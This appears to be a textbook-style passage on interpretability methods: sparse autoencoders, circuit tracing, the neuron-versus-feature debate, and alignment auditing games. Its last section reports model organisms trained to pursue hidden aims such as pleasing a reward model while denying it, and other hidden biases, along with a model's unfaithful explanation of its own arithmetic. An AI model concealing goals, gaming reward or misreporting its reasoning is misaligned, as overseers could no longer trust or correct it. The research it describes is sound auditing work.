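Networks don't always learn this method, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They describe another method, the "pizza", that similar networks learned for the same task. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°, halfway between their angles. Doubling that gives 462.9°, the same total as before, without multiplying one number's cosine by the other's.

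The midpoint has a weakness. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, it lies close to the centre and its direction is faint. The scores therefore depend on the gap between a and b:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

At k = 1, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3, which have the same sum. At k = 2, it is 0.90 for 6 and 3, so a second frequency can compensate where the first is weak.

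Both kinds of network can get every sum right, but the pattern of their scores can still distinguish them. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, and object to treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of mechanisms.

Which method a network uses depends on details of the network and its training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites this result but proposes a more abstract algorithm that such networks share. The two positions are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Both networks add using angles, but only one multiplies cosines. A developer who wanted to edit the multiplication step would need the more detailed description.

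### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure understanding of a network by how short a proof of its accuracy an explanation makes possible, rather than by how convincing the explanation is. The proof must guarantee that the network is right on at least a given share of its inputs. Running the network on every input is one such proof. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it is very long unless there are few inputs.

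The networks were small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, testing every possible input takes about 16.8 million runs. A researcher who knows that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output can check those two claims separately. In simplified form, comparing the attention for every pair of numbers takes 4,096 checks, and checking the copying takes 64 more. The proof must then allow for the worst effect that attention to the smaller numbers could have. The guarantee is close to the true accuracy if that effect is small, but very weak if the explanation is wrong.

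Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the small, irregular remainder that an explanation leaves out. A short proof has to assume the worst about each irregularity, and these allowances add up. Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 sums, so they could know the accuracy even with 5% of the variance unexplained. In a large language model nobody can run every input, and the unexplained part is much bigger.

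A short proof is also no guarantee of a readable explanation.

### Causal abstraction

The tests on the addition network all compared the effects of interventions with what the explanation predicted. Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a general definition. By this definition, an algorithm explains a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's intermediate values so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects.

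Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the definition with an algorithm that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are the same, checks whether the last two are the same, and outputs 1 if the checks agree. In a small network that implements it, two neurons do the first check:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

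The two activations are equal if x1 and x2 are the same, and unequal otherwise.

To test the mapping, we run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so the output is 1. Next we run it on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs, and copy g1 and g2 from this run into the first one. The corresponding change in the algorithm turns the first check from "same" to "different", so its output becomes 0, and the network's output should too. Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

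Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on a version of this task, they found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two checks. They found a match only after rotating the activations, that is, reading them along new directions, such as the sum and the difference of two neurons, instead of one neuron at a time. Such mappings make it possible to find algorithms in real networks, but they also raise the question of how much freedom the mapping should have.

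### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these methods lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right outputs with everything else removed, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted their activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

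Their other approach started from an algorithm and used interventions to look for it in the network. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's values.

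The first count is high partly because the test is easy to pass. A circuit that works on its own may not be the one the full network relies on. Many labels will also fit when the inputs are just two binary values with some added noise. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they passed a test based on interventions.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but still left more than one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

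Two papers from 2026 find similar problems in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of the neuron groups that researchers would report as a circuit, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

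Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations. Williams and colleagues defend using different explanations for different purposes, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail the same. If one explanation puts a step in the first layer and another puts it in the second, they can't both be right about where the network carries it out. Choosing the simplest explanation also failed to narrow them down to one.

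### Mappings that do the computation themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proving under fairly mild assumptions that if the mapping can take any form, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm.

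An unrestricted mapping can work out the original input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in the mapping, and the network only supplies the input and output. Powerful probes raise a similar problem.

Experiments showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings between the models and a simple algorithm based on the order of the names. Agreement was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the same-or-different task, agreement exceeded 80% for a network with random weights.

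Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute that it makes the definition useless. A researcher can use even a contrived mapping to control the network's output for the inputs it covers. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child really uses the same-or-different algorithm to compare shapes and faces, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, and failure would mean the explanation was too general.

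The mango experiment supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on names that had not appeared in training, agreement was low. But the same mappings had worked well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that matters.

### Restrictions on the mapping

The theorem doesn't apply when the mapping is limited to rotations, because a rotation can't carry out an arbitrary computation. In one of Sutter and colleagues' language models, rotations came close to full agreement only after the model had learned the task, whereas flexible mappings agreed from the start. But a search limited to rotations can miss a real mechanism, because some small recurrent networks store a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of an activation pattern rather than its direction.

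Even mappings that go only slightly beyond rotations can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Suppose one number in the model's activations records the subject's gender but has no effect on the verb. Suppose also that a second number controls the verb, which is plural when that number is above zero. A sentence about a man, with activation (−1, −0.5), and one about a woman, with activation (1, −0.5), then both get singular verbs.

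Now suppose that a researcher reads the activations along the diagonal, by adding the two numbers. The man's sentence scores −1.5 and the woman's 0.5. To give the man's sentence the woman's score, the researcher adds 1 to both of its numbers, which moves it along the diagonal to (0, 0.5). This swap makes the verb plural, so it looks as if gender controls the verb, though the model never uses gender to choose the verb's form.

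The researchers produced this effect in a real language model by allowing a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions. They also found a more plausible case. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B might carry a one from the units to the tens, as people do when they add 27 and 64. Rotations had not revealed the carried one, but the slightly more flexible mapping revealed something that passed the swap test.

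Two further checks suggested that it was spurious. The first was to plot the activations in the two dimensions. With a real feature, ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their output. Here, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, but a perpendicular direction controlled the answer. The second check was to remove both dimensions, which reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model might also still carry a one in some other form.

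A claim based on swaps is therefore much stronger if the mapping is simple, works on new kinds of input and fails on a network with random weights, and if removing the supposed mechanism damages the behaviour. These conditions rule out many false explanations, though more than one explanation may still meet them. The explanation of the addition network met the last condition, since removing its ten directions left the network unable to add. Those directions also came from a simple linear reading of the activations.

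## Neurons, features and circuits in large language models

To explain how a network works, researchers have to identify its parts. In the addition network, the important parts were cosines and sines of a few frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues could recognise because they knew the mathematics of the task. For most of what a large language model does, researchers have no formula to look for, and they have mainly tried two kinds of part, neurons and features. Neurons are easy to find because they belong to the network's design, but a neuron may not have one clear function. Features are properties of the input that the model represents, often as directions in the space of activations, and a direction can involve thousands of neurons. Many researchers switched from neurons to features in the early 2020s, but in October 2026 one of the people whose work had persuaded them argued that this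 was a mistake.

### The cat-and-car neuron

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This worked well for some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early research, such as the neurons in its early layers that responded to curves. But another neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to do several unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

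A circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 suggested why one neuron might respond to unrelated things. In this circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons, in a combination that later neurons could recognise. A network with too few neurons to give each feature its own might do this with many unrelated features.

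Language models looked even less promising. In 2023 Anthropic researchers had a rater score neurons from a small one-layer model for interpretability, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

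### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and worked out when it will. Their networks had to squeeze a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the original:

h = W × x

x′ = max(0, Wᵀ × h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back. If h has two numbers, there is room for only two directions at right angles. But three directions fit if they are 120° apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies the two numbers in h by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. With b at zero, these are the readings:

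| Features on | h | Readings | After negatives become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and max(0, …) sets it to zero. When two features are active at once, each is recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

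This arrangement works better the less often features occur together. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in half of all inputs. If each is on 1% of the time, two or more are on in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that stored just two features would miss the third in 1% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks with two dimensions and five features. When features were on often, the networks kept only the two most important ones. When features were rare, the networks began to overlap them. Most things a language model might represent, such as a particular town, are very rare in its training text.

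The example also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two numbers in h are neurons, the first responds to all three features. But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network could store just two features along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

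### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store its features in superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation a, typically thousands of numbers, into a much longer list f of feature strengths. Its decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activation, â:

f = max(0, E × a + c)

â = D × f + d

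Training adjusts E, D, c and d to make this total small over a large number of activations:

Σ(a − â)² + λ × Σf

The first sum is the reconstruction error, and the second is the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. To keep both low, the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a few features. Each column of D gives the direction for one feature and has a fixed length, so the autoencoder can't reduce the total strength just by lengthening the columns.

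Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example, and the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which arose because features 1 and 2 were on. The strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both rebuild it exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so raising every strength by 1 doesn't change the result. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for both answers, but the penalty is lower for the right one, (1, 1, 0), because its strengths add up to 2 rather than 5.

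The penalty can also favour features that the model doesn't use. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the same activation with a single strength of 1. When features 1 and 2 often occur together, treating the pair as one feature gives a lower total, whether or not the model treats them that way. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

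Early results were nevertheless impressive. The features from Anthropic's one-layer model were much easier to label than its neurons. In 2024 the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a publicly used model. One activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When researchers forced this feature to a very high value, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

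### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

A basic problem was that the autoencoders left out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually makes its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability research were unaware of this, partly because almost all papers on sparse autoencoders reported the damage as a simple change in loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further reductions take more computation as loss gets lower. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now works at Google DeepMind, replied that converting changes in loss into amounts of computation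 is hard to do well and that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of an autoencoder.

In March 2025 Nanda's team published a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. After this and several other disappointing attempts, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

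Chris Potts of Stanford University cites a similar result in notes titled *Methodological disaster zone*, reporting that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in models and steering with them. Both comparisons concern concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, which favours probes because they are trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders could still be useful for finding things that nobody thought to label, but researchers would then need another way to check that the findings are real.

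A plausible label is not enough to validate a feature. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard statistics didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from AI research, including sparse autoencoders that yield plausible features for networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. A random network still responds to its input, so some of its directions will respond mostly to, say, text with many digits. Finding a feature for digits in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training produced it, or that the model uses it.

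### Circuit tracing

A list of features also doesn't show how a model gets from one feature to the next. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' output instead of rebuilding its own input. A feature at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so a step that the model spreads over several layers can appear just once. The original model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.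 For a smaller test model, the best replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer, they add an error term for whatever it missed, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected version gives exactly the original model's output for that prompt. It also makes a feature's direct contribution to a later feature easy to calculate, as the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and its connection to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. A program removes the weak contributions, and a person groups similar features and labels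 the groups.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement model could reach the same output through different steps. To test it, the researchers exchanged the Texas features in the original model for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The test follows the same reasoning as causal abstraction, but it covers a few interventions on one prompt rather than a whole algorithm.

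### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "36 + 59 =" without writing out any steps. The attribution graph contains two main paths to the answer. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to features for a sum of about 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer requires both paths. If the first narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the second narrows it to 95, the only one that ends in 5.

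When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. That method is correct, but it doesn't faithfully explain this answer, because the graph has no step in which the model carries a 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums in its activations. On this account the model isn't hiding its method, because describing addition and doing it are separate skills, and the first has no access to the second.

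The case gives a clear reason not to take a model's account of its own method as evidence of that method, but it doesn't show that such accounts are always wrong. Experiments on written reasoning suggest that if the model had written out the digits and the carried 1 before answering, it might well have used them. The account of the model's internal computation is also less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, because it depends on features from an imperfect replacement for the model and on labels that people chose.

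Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they thought they had found only a small part of the mechanism. Following a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. When the error terms carry much of the influence, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained.

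### Cammarata's case for neurons

Sparse autoencoders and replacement models are necessary only if neurons are unreadable. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that neurons are mostly readable and that researchers misread the original evidence. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposedly hidden, so the network can't have been storing it there for later use. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share.

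The stronger evidence comes from retraining. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same images, but with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were now readable, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, because the small versions should then have been the most tangled.

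For language models, Cammarata counts "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. The neurons in most current models multiply two weighted sums together, after passing one of them through a function similar to max(0, …), so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% made no sense yet.

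The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and treats the later uses as offshoots of the first, but a stricter judge could count two jobs. The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges these problems, calls the figure a broad pointer, and says it is there because early reviewers wanted a number.

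Older evidence points the other way for at least one network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand. This result is a reason not to extend the claim to all neural networks, but it doesn't directly contradict Cammarata, who blames the muddle in old networks on their design.

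### Measurements on language models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, relies less on judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts for every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

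Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used only the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. This model was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random passages. Using random passages makes the test easier, because even a description that is too broad can score well. For example, random text seldom mentions any American state, so if a neuron fires only on Colorado, the description "American states" would do almost as well as "Colorado". In ordinary text, the share of predicted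 firings that are real could also be far below 95%. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the model is wrong about 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The model would correctly flag 95 passages but wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

Two other tests were harder. In the first, the researchers switched neurons off and substituted activations that a model had predicted for each token from the descriptions. Where activations were strong, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. In the second, agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were only vaguely right.

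*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studies neurons through their outputs. An MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the model's running total, multiplied by its activation, and the paper uses the Jacobian lens to interpret these directions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases its output adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

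In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of cases rather than neurons, so it can't confirm Cammarata's 90%. It also depends on a lens that captures only part of what an activation represents. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* that noisy positions in the text distort the averages behind the lens. But Shone and Dunlap also tested their readings by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

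Superposition may be real in one part of a model and rare in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons all add to the same 4,096 numbers for each token. Linsefors argues that if features also overlapped in the neurons, they would interfere too much. This would reconcile the worked example with Cammarata's findings, since the two numbers in h could represent a tiny residual stream rather than neurons.

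### Objections, and the number of neurons per token

Cammarata's essay drew criticism within days. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Nanda's view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

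Potts's 2025 essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues for judging the field's claims one at a time instead of dismissing the field. It was fair to call an essay a hunch when it called itself a working hypothesis, but that criticism came before the November measurements, which partly answer it. Hilton's objection still stands, because most neurons could have labels while people still understand very little of the model. The 0.01% figure is more an indication of scale than a result, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand.

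The number of neurons is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, using the 2.9% rise in loss as the limit. In every family of models without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

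| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days.

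The same study qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that every token uses. With that expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together is fairer and lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. A neuron that receives only computer code will look like a specialist in code. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used. Bushnaq's point about loss applies to neurons as much as to autoencoders, so a 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a good deal of lost training.

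Not all of those neurons matter to any given question, and most may help with spelling, grammar or topics unrelated to the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. J Bostock, replying to a summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), sees it as a main benefit that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without first training a replacement. That would remove the error terms that come from an imperfect substitute, but researchers would still have to read the graph.

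### Naming the parts and explaining the behaviour

The textbook's network shows why labels are not enough. Both of its neurons have perfect labels, but changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1 changes what the network computes from "exactly one input is on" to "at least one input is on" without changing either label. A researcher who knew only the labels couldn't tell which of the two it computes. The missing weight is easy to look up in a network with two neurons, but with 286,000 neurons, understanding the connections is most of the problem.

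The labels "about 92" and "ends in 5" likewise explain the answer to 36 + 59 only because the researchers also found how the two combine. Cammarata's 90%, the 95% accuracy of the descriptions and the 1% of double contributions all concern single neurons. Circuit tracing gave insight for a quarter of prompts. That figure concerns behaviour, so it is more relevant to someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, even though it is older and much less encouraging.

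testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations, and do so better than someone could by just reading the prompt. If a prompt is about Colorado, a reader could predict that the model will write about Colorado without knowing that a Colorado neuron is active. The post suggests testing explanations on harder material, including gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

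In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had. They did better at changing a model's behaviour. Adding a neuron's direction to the activations worked about as well as adding a direction trained for that purpose. The pair also examined models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how.

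## Audits of models with deliberately hidden behaviour

An explanation method is useful to an auditor if it uncovers something the auditor would otherwise have missed. This is hard to measure on an ordinary model because nobody knows everything there is to find. Researchers therefore run auditing games. One team trains a model to have a particular aim or habit and to deny it, and a second team, which hasn't been told what it is, investigates. The first team knows the answer, so it can compare how often investigators succeed with and without a given tool. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the species that biologists study as stand-ins for others.

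### The model that tried to please its grader

The best-known auditing game is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores their responses. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Its hidden aim was to get high scores from the reward model, and it added chocolate to recipes to serve that aim.

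*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim, and three found it. Among other methods, they could question the model and inspect features from a sparse autoencoder. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success depended crucially on access to the training data. Anyone who searches those documents for "reward model" soon finds the invented study, without needing to understand the model's internals.

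Even a tool that reads activations can succeed because of the data it was trained on. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents replaced the human investigators. They could find the model's hidden aim with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

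The researchers therefore repeated the audit with tools trained only on general text. To succeed, an agent had to do more than notice that the model added chocolate to recipes. It had to establish that the model represented its habits as documented biases of reward models. Agents with an activation verbalizer could do this without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found "known reward model biases" in the verbalizer's descriptions of the response. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for why the model added it, and it didn't reliably help.

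This is better evidence that internals can help an auditor, but the researchers had some advantages. They read a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers for a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual habits but never reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the invented study. It is also hard to decide how long to train a verbalizer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that long training made verbalizers worse at some auditing tasks, and an auditor who didn't know the right answers would have trouble noticing the decline.

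Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a different tool on an open copy of the same model organism. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its learned habits. The model described 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned the aim of getting high scores from a reward model. An auditor using the adapter could therefore have found many of the biases without discovering the aim behind them.

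### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model organism can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

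| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, using many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
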